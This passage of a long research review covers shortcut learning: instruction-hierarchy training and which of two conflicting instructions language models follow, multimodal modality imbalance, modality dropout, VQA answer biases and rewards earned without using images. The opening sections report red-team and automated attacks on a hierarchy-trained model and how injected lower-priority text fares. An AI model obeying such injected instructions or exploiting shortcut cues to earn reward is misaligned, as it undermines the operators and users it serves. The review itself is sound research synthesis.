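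When the researchers left the look-alikes out of the training data, the average on the hierarchy benchmarks rose slightly, to 95.7%, but the average score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and a helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who measured only obedience to the hierarchy would have chosen the dataset without look-alikes and missed these losses.

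The refusal shortcut probably came mainly from the simplest tasks, several of which only required keeping a secret. When the researchers removed those tasks too, the score on harmless requests recovered to 89.9%. The remaining tasks combined several requirements or called for specific output, which a refusal would not provide.

People paid to find failures in the improved model still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%, and a model trained specifically to attack it became steadily more successful. It is also unclear how much the improved model relies on the role. In IH-Challenge, the hostile text is always in the lower-priority message, so wording still correlates with role, as in the data behind the GPT-3.5 result. The look-alikes weaken that correlation but don't remove it. On OpenAI's internal tests, accuracy rose to 95% on conflicts between system and user and between developer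 and user, but stayed at 86% between system and developer. The model may have learned more about distrusting users than about ranking all the roles. Repeating the GPT-3.5 test on the improved model, with the same override in a higher and a lower role, would help show how much it relies on the role.

### Separating position, role and label

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested how the system role affects which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. It compared putting one instruction in the system message and its opposite in the user's message with putting both in a single user message. Moving the first instruction into the system message made three of the eight models more likely to follow it and three less likely, and had almost no effect on the other two. The rate of following it rose by 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and fell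 by 29 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

But this comparison also splits one message into two, as well as changing the role. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, showed that the split matters by itself. They tested 26 configurations of 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, with reasoning on and off where possible. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the instructions were in separate non-system messages, models followed the first 23% to 63% of the time. Some of Llama's 29-point drop may therefore come from the split and not from the system role, although Laddha and colleagues did not test Llama.

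Even a change of language can mark the boundary between instructions. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-priority instruction more often when it was in a different language from the lower-priority one, with an average gain of 3 points.

Laddha and colleagues kept each instruction's wording fixed and varied how it reached the model. Their 1,080 scenarios included choosing a tool, choosing where to write a file and formatting an answer. The conflicting instructions came from the operator (the business deploying the model), the user, a tool result or a saved note. The table shows the range within each family, as a percentage of the replies that followed one of the instructions.

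| Family | The operator's instruction, sent first in the system or developer message, wins | The later of two instructions from the other sources wins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6–17 | 69–89 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12–42 | 60–81 |
| gpt-oss | 63–76 | 51–58 |

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow the hierarchy, which fits their higher scores in the first column. But they often asked a question instead of acting. The smaller model followed the operator's instruction in 35% of all usable replies, and the larger one did so in 51%.

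The researchers also sent the operator's instruction as a user message that began with "Operator policy for this deployment" or a similar label. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, this worked better than using the real system or developer message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. The gap may come from the tool descriptions rather than the role itself, because the chat formats also put those descriptions in the system or developer message. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, using the real role caused no clear loss in any configuration.

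For gpt-oss, the role clearly had an effect of its own when the operator's instruction came last. The model followed that instruction over the competing one 88% of the time when it was a developer message, but only 54% to 63% of the time when it was labelled user text.

Most of these tests used one-line instructions with no surrounding text. For 50 of the tool and file scenarios, Laddha and colleagues also embedded each instruction in realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words. With this added text, when instructions from users, tool results and saved notes conflicted, the model followed the later one more than half the time in 25 of the 26 configurations. The gpt-oss models also followed the operator's instruction less often, with the rate falling from 76% to 46% for the smaller model and from 85% to 70% for the larger one. One possible reason is that the instruction was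 now a sentence in the middle of a long prompt, much like the key instruction that Wang and colleagues placed after filler.

Favoring the later instruction is often sensible, since people correct themselves. It becomes a shortcut when the model follows a web page or an old note over the user because that text appears later. None of the 14 models was trained on IH-Challenge, so the study doesn't show whether that dataset would prevent this shortcut. Its results do show that a hierarchy benchmark should vary the order and length of messages as well as their roles.

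Agents make this harder because they may take instructions from more sources than there are roles. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that training fixes the set of role labels. A developer can instead write a priority number beside each instruction. With reasoning on, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed these numbers in 95% of the replies where it chose an instruction, compared with 76% with reasoning off.

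Training data can vary a message's role independently of its position only as far as the chat format allows. Qwen 3.5's format rejects a system message that doesn't come first, so a model trained in that format can always identify the system message by its position. Developers can still vary where the key instruction appears within the system message and the order of the user and tool messages that follow.

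## Why does one modality dominate training, and does hiding it help?

Giving a model an extra source of information can make it less accurate. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise human actions in Kinetics, a set of about 260,000 video clips in 400 classes. The inputs were the video frames, the soundtrack and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves. Each modality (kind of input) had its own encoder, which turned the raw input into features, and a final classifier combined the features (late fusion). The table gives accuracy in percent.

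| Inputs | Trained together | Best one trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and sound | 71.4 | 72.6 |
| Frames and optical flow | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Sound and optical flow | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| All three | 70.0 | 72.6 |

A network with frames and sound could match the frames-only network by ignoring the sound, so a better solution existed that training did not find. The sound also carried useful information, since a sound-only network scored 19.7%, where guessing would score 0.25%. But on a set of sound events, the combined network clearly beat both single-input networks.

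### Overfitting at different rates

Wang and colleagues blame overfitting, where a network learns patterns in the training data that don't hold elsewhere. The network trained on frames and sound did better than the frames-only network on training clips and worse on new ones. Sound overfitted fastest and frames slowest, so no single training schedule suited both. Ordinary dropout, which switches off random features during training, raised accuracy only to 72.9%.

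One remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each modality its own classifier and loss, alongside a classifier for the combination. Over a stretch of training, it measures G, how much a classifier's loss on held-out data falls, and O, how much the gap between its held-out and training losses grows. Each loss then gets a weight proportional to G/O². If two classifiers improve equally but one overfits three times as much, its loss gets a ninth of the other's weight.

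On Kinetics, the frames got a weight of 0.63, the sound 0.01 and the combination 0.36. Accuracy rose to 74.7% with these weights, and to 75.8% when the weights were recalculated during training. Equal weights gave only 70.8%. Most of the classes that improved the most have a characteristic sound, such as clapping and laughing.

### How a confident modality slows the others

An extra modality can do harm through overfitting, but a modality can also be undertrained. In *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022) trained an audio-visual network on VGGSound, a set of videos of sound events. It outperformed networks trained on only audio or only video, but each of its encoders was worse than the same encoder trained alone.

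They trace this to the error signal that the encoders share. With two possible answers, late fusion adds a margin m from the strong modality to a margin w from the weak one:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(m + w))).

If θ is any weight in the weak encoder, the chain rule gives

∂loss/∂θ = −s · ∂w/∂θ, where s = 1/(1 + e^(m + w)).

The strong modality affects this gradient only through s, the probability of the wrong answer, just as the camera slowed learning from the instruction in the two-feature model. Suppose the weak modality contributes a margin of 0.2, which gives an s of 0.45 on its own. If the strong modality adds a margin of 3, s drops to 0.04, and the weak encoder's steps become eleven times smaller even though its input has not changed.

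When the strong modality is wrong by the same margin, s is 0.94. The weak encoder therefore learns mostly from examples the strong modality gets wrong, unless the network memorises them first. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) describes an extreme case with three synthetic channels made from ImageNet photographs. The encoder that received nearly all the data scored 74.4% when trained alone but 2.6% inside the combined network. Apparently the combined network reached zero training loss before any encoder had learned useful features. No modality dominated, so a shrinking error signal can hurt the strongest input too.

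### Speed, luck and the first steps

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, propose that networks are greedy: they rely on whichever modality they learn fastest and stop learning from the rest. To measure this, they compare a network's accuracy with and without information from the second modality:

utilisation of the second = (accuracy with both − accuracy with the first only) / accuracy with both.

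In a network that recognised hand gestures from depth and color video, the utilisation was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for color, meaning that color added almost nothing once the network had depth. As a control, Wu and colleagues gave networks two copies of the same input. The imbalance in utilisation averaged zero across many training runs, whereas with different inputs it consistently favoured one of them.

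When no modality is faster to learn, the random starting weights can determine which one dominates. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that joint training of a simple late-fusion network learns only the modalities that happen to correlate better with their encoders' starting weights. In their network, a neuron's response to a small signal x grows as x^q, with q at least 3. The gradient grows as x^(q−1), so with q = 3, a neuron that starts with twice the signal gets four times the gradient, and its lead widens. The neglected modality matters later, on examples where the dominant one carries too little information.

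The proof covers single-layer encoders, but Huang and colleagues saw something similar when they classified products from pictures and text. The picture encoder from joint training scored zero on some classes that a picture-only network could recognise.

Speed, luck and the shared error signal are compatible explanations, and all of them make the start of training important. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found that early training affects how networks combine two sources, even when the sources are equally informative, such as two views of one scene. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that blurring the images early in training lowered final performance, and that training for longer did not restore it.

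### Slowing the stronger modality

Peng and colleagues' remedy, on-the-fly gradient modulation (OGM), takes smaller steps in the stronger modality's encoder. For each batch of examples, it adds up the probability that each modality alone would give to the right answers. If ρ is the stronger modality's total divided by the weaker one's, OGM multiplies the stronger encoder's gradient by

k = 1 − tanh(αρ),

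where α sets the strength. With averages of 0.9 and 0.5, ρ is 1.8, and with α = 0.5 the stronger encoder learns at 28% of its normal rate. A version called OGM-GE also adds random noise to the gradients, because shrinking them removes some of the noise that helps networks generalise.

Results from 2026 differ widely. In *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026) tested OGM-GE and their own method, which enlarges the weaker encoder's gradients. Their method identifies the weaker encoder using a probe on each encoder's features, and the probes send no gradients back into the encoders. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over five runs, on CREMA-D (emotions in short clips of actors speaking) and Kinetics-Sounds (actions that can be both seen and heard).

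| Training | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 61.6 | 79.1 |
| Slow the stronger encoder (OGM-GE) | 69.1 | 77.3 |
| Speed up the weaker encoder | 62.7 | 79.2 |
| Both | 71.5 | 77.3 |

On CREMA-D, slowing the stronger encoder gave most of the gain. Speeding up the weaker one added 1.6 points to OGM-GE in a larger comparison with 15 runs each. On AVE, another audio-visual dataset, using both methods gained 0.7 points with pretrained encoders but lost 4.6 with randomly initialized ones. Vo and colleagues suggest that the randomly initialized encoders were both undertrained, so slowing either one hurt performance.

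They describe their boost as fading when the modalities are balanced. But the formula divides each modality's shortfall by the largest shortfall, so when there are two modalities, the weaker one gets almost the full boost unless the gap is practically zero. They also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish an undertrained modality from an uninformative one, and would amplify pure noise.

*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) found no reliable benefit from several balancing methods when models judged a speaker's sentiment from text, sound and video. The tests used two datasets and five runs per result. On the smaller dataset, plain late fusion scored 74.4% with text and video, while the balancing methods OGM and OGM-GE scored 75.0% and 73.5%. With sound and video, every balancing method did worse than plain late fusion, by 1.2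 to 7.6 points.

The optimiser may explain part of the disagreement. Kaffeza and colleagues mainly used Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If OGM shrinks an encoder's gradients to 28% of their original size, the divisor soon shrinks by about the same factor, and the step hardly changes. Vo and colleagues found that Adam cancelled most of their scaling, and that their gains came mainly with plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no such divisor. The sentiment results are therefore weak evidence about rescaling with plain gradient descent.

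Better balance also doesn't always produce better encoders. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) reports that probes on the video encoder for VGGSound scored 15.6% after both ordinary training and OGM-GE. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, OGM-GE raised the optical-flow encoder's score from 48.1% to 65.0%. *Diversity through Bounded Agreement* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares OGM-GE with DGL, a newer method that separates the encoders' gradients. On CREMA-D, the video encoder scored 40.1% with OGM-GE and 70.3% with DGL, while accuracy with both inputs was 68.8% with OGM-GE and 77.7% with DGL.

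### Fast learning is not the same as useful learning

Kaffeza and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies with any optimiser. Training losses and gradients measure how quickly a modality fits the training data, not how much it helps on new data. They built an artificial task where a fast modality predicted every training label but was misleading at test time, while a slow modality stayed informative. OGM-GE strongly slowed the fast modality, yet test accuracy was 10.1% with and without it. When the fast modality was reliable, OGM-GE slowed it in the same way, and accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.4%.

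The two-feature model suggests why slowing a shortcut may not remove it. Slowing the camera's updates to 28% of their original rate would cut its lead over the instruction from 25:1 to 7:1, and the model would still follow the camera whenever the two conflicted. OGM also stops slowing a modality once the two are equally good, so at best neither one dominates.

Another of their tasks required both modalities. Only one modality carried the label in each example, and the model had to compare a bit in the first with a bit in the second to find out which. Plain late fusion scored 88%, and OGM lowered this to 76%. One possible reason is that OGM abruptly cuts a modality's learning rate as soon as it gets slightly ahead. With α = 0.5, the rate drops to 54% of its normal value, so chance differences between two equal modalities repeatedly slow their training.

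Kaffeza and colleagues recommend judging a modality by its accuracy on held-out data. *MOSAIC* (Chowdhury, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a model with several tasks. It gives each modality its own parameters and regularly measures on validation data how much the modality helps each task. The more a modality helps a task, the more that task influences the modality's parameters. On four tasks about Japanese conversations, the model's average score was 7.4 points higher than that of a model with shared parameters. But if the validation data contains the same shortcut cue as the training data, these measurements would not reveal the shortcut.

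### Hiding a whole modality

Modality dropout withholds an entire input at random during training, so the model has to learn to work without it. Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) used it for gesture recognition in *ModDrop*. They initialised the part of the network for each channel separately, then gradually joined the parts while randomly dropping channels. The classifier could still make meaningful predictions with one or more channels missing. Their system placed first among 17 teams in a 2014 gesture-recognition challenge, but it also combined several spatial and temporal scales, so the result wasn't due to dropout alone.

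AV-HuBERT, a model that learns speech from sound and lip movements, uses modality dropout because sound is much easier to connect to words than video is. *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction* (2022) introduced the model, and *Is Lip Region-of-Interest Sufficient for Lipreading?* (2022) also sets out the procedure. For each training sequence, the program does the following:

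1. It masks some stretches of the sound and, independently, some stretches of the video.
2. It decides at random whether to keep both streams or only one. If it keeps only one, it keeps the sound with a set probability and the video otherwise.
3. It sets the other stream's features to zero for the whole sequence, then joins the two sets of features.
4. The model predicts which group of similar speech frames each masked frame belongs to.

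Dropping the whole audio sequence matters because a model missing only a few frames of sound could fill them in from the surrounding sound. The method suits lip-reading well because the model will later get video without sound, as it does in training when the audio is dropped.

In driving, the unwanted cue is often the car's own recent motion. A car that has been slowing down will usually stop, so a network can predict braking without using the stop sign. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), which trained a driving model on recordings of expert drivers, hid the past motion in some training examples. But its discussion gives most of the credit to synthesised variations on the experts' driving and extra losses that penalised bad driving. These let the model avoid collisions and off-road driving, although the recordings contained no examples of either.

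### Making a text decoder read its code

Researchers have also hidden words to make a network use a neglected input. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) trained an encoder to compress a sentence into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder to rebuild the sentence from it. The decoder wrote one word at a time and could also see the previous words, which predict the next one so well that the decoder largely ignored the code. The encoder put very little information into the code.

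Word dropout hides some of the preceding words from the decoder. The paper compares models that kept 100%, 75%, 50% and 0% of them. With more words hidden, the code held more information and the generated sentences became more varied. When too many were hidden, the sentences repeated words and became ungrammatical, because the decoder also needs the preceding words to write well. *Generating Sentences Using a Dynamic Canvas* (2018) later trained a standard decoder with 30% of the words dropped. It trained its own decoder both with and without dropout, to show that a different architecture can keep using the code even when no words are hidden.

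### Adapting the dropout to the model

Recent methods adjust which input they hide, or how much of it, as training goes on. *AMB-DSGDN* (Wang, Shou and colleagues, 2026) recognises emotions in conversations from text, sound and video. It calculates a dropout rate from each modality's relative performance, randomly removes that share of the dominant modality's features and scales up the rest. If 30% of the features are dropped, multiplying the rest by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, keeps the average the same.

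Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Modality Equilibrium Matters*, instead train the modalities in turn, starting with the one that currently contributes least and passing what the model learns from each to the next. They report a gain of 3.4% on CREMA-D over earlier methods. Both approaches aim to make the modalities contribute more equally. The dropout method will hide dominant text whether it dominates because people express their feelings in words or because the model is using a shortcut.

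### What hiding the camera teaches the robot

In the lab example, where the camera angle always matches the instruction, hiding the camera feature in some recordings forces the model to learn the instruction, because it has no other cue. But the camera angle and the instruction still agree in every recording that has both, so the rule "use the camera angle if it is there, and read the instruction if it isn't" makes no errors at any dropout rate below 100%.

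The linear two-feature model can't learn that rule, because it has one weight for the camera whether or not anything is missing. It therefore gives dropout its best chance. Let a and b again be the contributions of the instruction and the camera, and let hiding a feature set it to zero. The same calculation as before, with a learning rate of 0.1, shows how long the instruction takes to outweigh the camera:

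| Training data | Steps until the instruction wins conflicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing hidden, no conflict examples | never |
| Instruction hidden in 25% of examples, camera in another 25% | never |
| Camera hidden in 50% | about 2,800 |
| Camera hidden in 90% | about 95 |
| Nothing hidden, 1% conflict examples | about 1,600 |
| Nothing hidden, 5% conflict examples | about 240 |
| Camera hidden in 50%, 5% conflict examples | about 105 |

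Hiding either feature at random, as AV-HuBERT does with its streams, never makes the model follow the instruction over the camera when they disagree. Examples with only the instruction increase a, but examples with only the camera increase b faster, and b eventually settles at ln 25, or about 3.2, above a. The model then answers almost perfectly from the instruction alone, so a test with one input removed would make it look safe, but it still gives the camera's object a probability of 96% when the two inputs disagree.

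Hiding only the camera works better, because the model then gets extra practice only with the instruction. But hiding the camera in 500 of every 1,000 examples still takes longer than adding 10 conflict examples. Hiding the camera is more useful as a supplement to conflict examples. When 5% of the examples are conflict examples, hiding the camera half the time cuts the number of steps by more than half.

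Wu and colleagues found that hiding one input from part of a real network during training helps, but that doing so at random helps less than choosing when to do it. Each training example contained a gray image of a digit and a colored one. The color strongly predicted the digit in training but predicted little in the test images. Ordinary joint training scored 45%. Adding random steps that cut the part of the network processing one image off from the other image, an idea based on modality dropout, raised the score to 74%. Choosing those steps according to which input the network was learning too slowly raised it to 91%.

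A network given only the gray images scored 99%, while the network given both gray and colored images scored 91%. The part of the second network that read the gray images also scored 99%, but the network averaged its output with that of the part that read the colored images. Training had taught the network to read the digit but not to ignore the color.

### How often to hide it

If the aim is to cope with missing inputs, the dropout rate can match how often each input will be missing in use. Conflicts between inputs are harder to plan for. Suppose the lab hides the camera in a share q of the recordings. The instruction then adds q bits of information on average, and a policy that uses only the camera scores 1 − q/2, because it has to guess when the camera is hidden. At q = 0.5, that is half a bit and a score of 75%, compared with zero bits and 100% when the camera is never hidden. But the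 instruction still adds nothing in recordings where the camera is visible, so a flexible network can learn to use the instruction only when the camera is hidden.

Hiding an input more often leaves more examples that the model can't answer whenever the task needs that input, as the robot needs the image to grasp the cup. With the lamp and the instruction "the other one", hiding either input leaves the model with a 50% chance of being right. If the lab hid each input independently in half the examples, the model could work out the answer in only a quarter of them.

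The lab can avoid this by hiding only the part of the input that carries the cue, or by replacing that part with the same part from another recording. Replacement leaves no gap for the network to detect. If the lab draws the replacements at random from both tasks, half of the altered recordings become conflict examples, so replacing the camera angle in 10% of recordings turns 5% of all recordings into conflict examples.

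## What changes when a question cannot be answered without the image?

Visual question answering gives a model an image and a question about it. In VQA, an early dataset for this task, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those beginning "How many". The people who wrote the questions could see the image, so they seldom asked about a clock tower unless there was one. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

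### Two images for each question

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) added a second image for each question to weaken these cues. Crowd workers looked through 24 similar images and picked one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. In the new dataset, VQA v2, the same question appears with two different answers, like the emails that the company paired with both instructions.

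The reliance on real photographs limited this method. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, for example because none of the 24 candidate photographs showed a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the second image turned out to have the same answer as the first.

A question-only model scored 48.2% on the original data and 43.0% on the balanced data. When the same question is paired with two images that have different answers, a model that can't see the images gets at most one answer right, so 43.0% means the question still predicted one of the two much of the time.

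Training on balanced data helped a little. The winner of a 2016 VQA competition scored 54.2% on the balanced test after training on the original data, and 56.1% after training on the same amount of balanced data. Balanced training also reduced how often another model gave both images in a pair the same answer, from 59.9% to 49.4%. The share of pairs in which it got both answers right rose from 13.5% to 17.7%.

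### Different answers in training and testing

In VQA v2, the same answers are still common in both the training and test sets, so a model can still gain accuracy by guessing them. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, therefore rearranged the data into VQA-CP ("changing priors"). They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, and put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. For example, the training set might contain all the "What color is the" questions whose answer is "white", and the test set all those whose answer is "black". The table gives accuracy in percent.

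| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening words | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Question only | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| SAN, a widely used model | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| MCB, the 2016 winner | 59.7 | 36.3 |

VQA-CP showed that models were guessing answers without using the image, but it didn't prevent them from doing so. The answers in its training set are more lopsided than those in the VQA v2 training set, because the regrouping breaks up the balanced pairs.

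Researchers then designed methods to score well on VQA-CP, but some worked for the wrong reason. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods that train a model to respond to the parts of an image that people consider relevant. The methods raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. When irrelevant parts were marked instead, the scores were 48.0% and 49.2%, and random parts worked equally well. Both methods lowered accuracy on the training data, which apparently made the model forget the common training answers. On VQA v2, where those answers still help, accuracy fell by about three points.

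A model can also exploit the VQA-CP test directly by preferring answers that were rare in training, because answers that are common for a type of question in the training set are rare in the test set, and the reverse. Like the word-overlap cue that never agreed with the label, answer frequency in training is still a usable cue when it is reliably wrong. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that many published methods relied on this pattern, and that most of them used the test set to choose their settings. Some very simple methods, including one that answered at random, beat the best published results on some types of question.

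Newer architectures did not remove the problem by themselves. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) found that accuracy dropped by at least 22% from VQA v2 to VQA-CP for every transformer-based model it tested.

### Rules that appear only in the examples

A model can also avoid using the images in its prompt's worked examples. In visual in-context learning, the model sees several labeled images, infers the rule that connects them to their labels, and applies it to a new image. *Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, on two such tasks from the TrueMICL benchmark. The model averaged 78.3% with an instruction that described the task, such as asking for the result of combining a blue and a red number, but 44.8% with a generic instruction to look at the examples and answer the last question.

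Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 12.8% on the Clock task and from 86.1% to 76.7% on the other task. The model could see the relevant details and infer the rules from text, since it scored 99.8% when it was given the examples as text or described the images first.

Shabtay and colleagues then built a training set, MIME, in which the rule appears only in the examples. Its 23,578 puzzles come from five sources, including polygons, colored grids that change by a hidden rule, and triangles with numbers at their corners. Each puzzle has one to five labeled images and a new image to label, and all the puzzles share the same generic instruction.

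A text-only model, used to check the puzzles, scored close to guessing on average. But it scored 23.0% on the polygon puzzles, where guessing scores 7.1%, and 11.5% on the triangle puzzles, where guessing scores 4.5%, so some of those answers must be possible to work out from the text.

Another variant hides each example's label with 50% probability during training but keeps its image, unlike modality dropout, which hides a whole input. The table shows average accuracy in percent on eleven tasks, with the generic instruction and with each task's own question.

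| Model and instruction | Before | Trained on MIME | Trained with labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, generic | 62.3 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, task's own | 69.8 | 77.6 | 76.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, generic | 57.2 | 65.3 | 64.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, task's own | 52.2 | 61.9 | 58.7 |
| Granite-Vision-4.1-4B, generic | 37.7 | 55.7 | 56.8 |
| Granite-Vision-4.1-4B, task's own | 21.6 | 53.2 | 48.3 |

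With the generic instruction, training on MIME raised accuracy by 8.1 to 18.0 points. After training, Qwen no longer needed the task's own question and did about equally well with either instruction. Two earlier methods that shift the model's attention towards the example images left its accuracy at 62.3%.

The other two models did better with the generic instruction even before training. So not all three models have the dependence on task descriptions that motivated MIME, although the training helped all of them.

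### How much does hiding the rule matter?

The most important control used the same puzzles but stated the rule in each training prompt. On the five TrueMICL tasks, Qwen then gained 12.1 points with two examples in the test prompt and 12.3 with four. When the training prompts hid the rule, it gained 17.0 and 22.0 points, about 5 and 10 more. More than half of the gain therefore remained when the rule was stated, although Shabtay and colleagues call hiding it necessary.

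The examples mattered more. When the researchers stated the rule and replaced the examples and new image with the new image alone, training raised average accuracy from 59.0% to 61.5%, compared with 76.2% for MIME.

Training on examples with many images was not enough either. The researchers retrained LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older model, on its original instruction data plus either MIME or an equal amount of ordinary multi-image conversation. TrueMICL accuracy rose from 18.9% to 39.7% with MIME and to 21.5% with the conversations. The conversations also lowered the score on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, from 84.2 to 54.1, while MIME left it about the same. MIME improved accuracy on only three of the five tasks.

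To check whether the trained models used the examples, Shabtay and colleagues shuffled the labels among them. With four examples, accuracy fell by 30.9 points for the original Qwen and 52.3 points for the trained one. The trained model started higher, but both ended up at about 36%, so its extra accuracy depended on correct pairs of images and labels. Shuffling the images instead had almost the same effect, but this also re-pairs images with labels, so it is hardly a separate test. Giving the trained model examples of a different rule cut its accuracy to 10%.

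### Hiding the examples' labels

The hidden-label variant matched plain training on average with the generic instruction, but scored 1.3 to 4.9 points lower on all three models with the tasks' own questions. A possible drawback of hiding labels is that some training puzzles become impossible to solve by inference. With three examples, all the labels are missing one time in eight, leaving nothing in the prompt to show how the images relate to the answers.

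The variant made attention to the example images steadier across tasks and numbers of examples, especially in the later layers. Attention is only weak evidence of reliance, but the model also handled unfamiliar prompts better. Removing the generic instruction at test time lowered the TrueMICL score by 6.8 points after plain training and by 0.5 after training with hidden labels.

### Rewards that don't require looking

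Developers often train vision-language models further with reinforcement learning on questions that a program can grade. A common method, GRPO, samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Rewarding right answers to questions about an image seems likely to teach the model to look more carefully.

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the images during training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and then tested it with and without the real diagrams. Before training, it scored 17.5% with the diagrams and 6.8% without them. The table shows how many points each version gained.

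| Shown with each training question | Tested with diagrams | Tested without |
|---|---|---|
| The diagram | 23.8 | 3.6 |
| A text caption of the diagram | 17.1 | 3.7 |
| No image | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| A gray rectangle | 12.5 | 3.2 |

Training without diagrams gave more than half of the full gain, and 78% of it with a 7-billion-parameter model. These gains appeared only when the test included diagrams, so a test with the images removed would suggest that the model had learned to use the diagrams. The pattern held on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer, so better formatting doesn't explain the result.

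Ye and colleagues then measured separate visual skills. Training on Geometry3K, with either diagrams or gray rectangles, made the small model about 14 points better at reading a value from a plot when the value's location was marked. The model hardly improved at finding a point by its name. In two longer runs of 400 steps with real diagrams, the score on geometry problems rose to about 44%, but accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. Those runs also differed in the image encoder's training, the data filter and the reward, so the length of training may not explain these changes.

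They argue that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward. If a model can earn it through better algebra or better guessing, it doesn't have to get better at using the image.

### Visual necessity and learnability

Ye and colleagues propose two conditions for training questions. The first is visual necessity, meaning that a right answer depends on the image. They estimate it by sampling 16 responses to each question with the image and 16 without. If b is the share of right answers with the image and q the share without it, the measure is

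Δq = b − q.

The second is learnability. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so correctness gives it nothing to learn from when all of them are right or all are wrong. If each response is right with probability p, a group of G responses contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

Ye and colleagues used groups of five, for which the probability is 94% when p is 0.5, 41% when p is 0.1, and 5% when p is 0.01.

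Developers need to check both conditions, because choosing questions by difficulty alone can favor those the model answers by guessing. A model that answers a yes-or-no question at random has a p of 0.5, which looks ideal for learning, but its Δq is zero.

To meet both conditions, the researchers drew pairs of scenes with labelled points on a grid. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point is K8 in both scenes of one pair, but it moves from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the answer changes. Other pairs change which point is lowest, or change something irrelevant. Half of the 2,880 training prompts ask only which point fits the description. Without the image, the original 7-billion-parameter model got 0.3% of its answers right.

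After 100 training steps on scenes with 8 or 12 points, the model's accuracy on new scenes with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Across four pairs of shorter runs, training with real images raised accuracy by an average of 32 percentage points, while training with gray rectangles instead lowered it by 3. However, the model trained with gray rectangles was almost never right during training, so it may have learned nothing because it got almost no reward.

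A better control kept the images and the reward but added a text caption to each training prompt. The captions often contained enough information to answer the question. This model received nearly full reward by the end of training, but it gained only 12 points with images alone, compared with 32 for the model trained without captions. The model learned much less about using images when it could often answer from the text.

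The skill carried over to finding named points in other coordinate plots, where accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. It carried over much less to reading marked plots and tables in other formats, where accuracy changed by at most 5 percentage points. These experiments don't show whether the same approach works on photographs.

### Harder questions about the same images

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, varied the question and kept the image fixed. They took 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. For the hardest version, they gave Gemini only the image, without the original question. All eleven models they tested did worse on this version than on the original questions. Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%, and Qwen3.5-9B from 69.3% to 42.0%.

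Singla and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models rely on the text, but the new questions may just be harder. In their test without images, six open models scored only 1% to 9%, even on the original questions, where they scored 40% to 69% with the image. The original questions therefore already required the image. Human reviewers also had to correct 42.8% of Gemini's answers to the hardest version, compared with 12% to 22% for the others.

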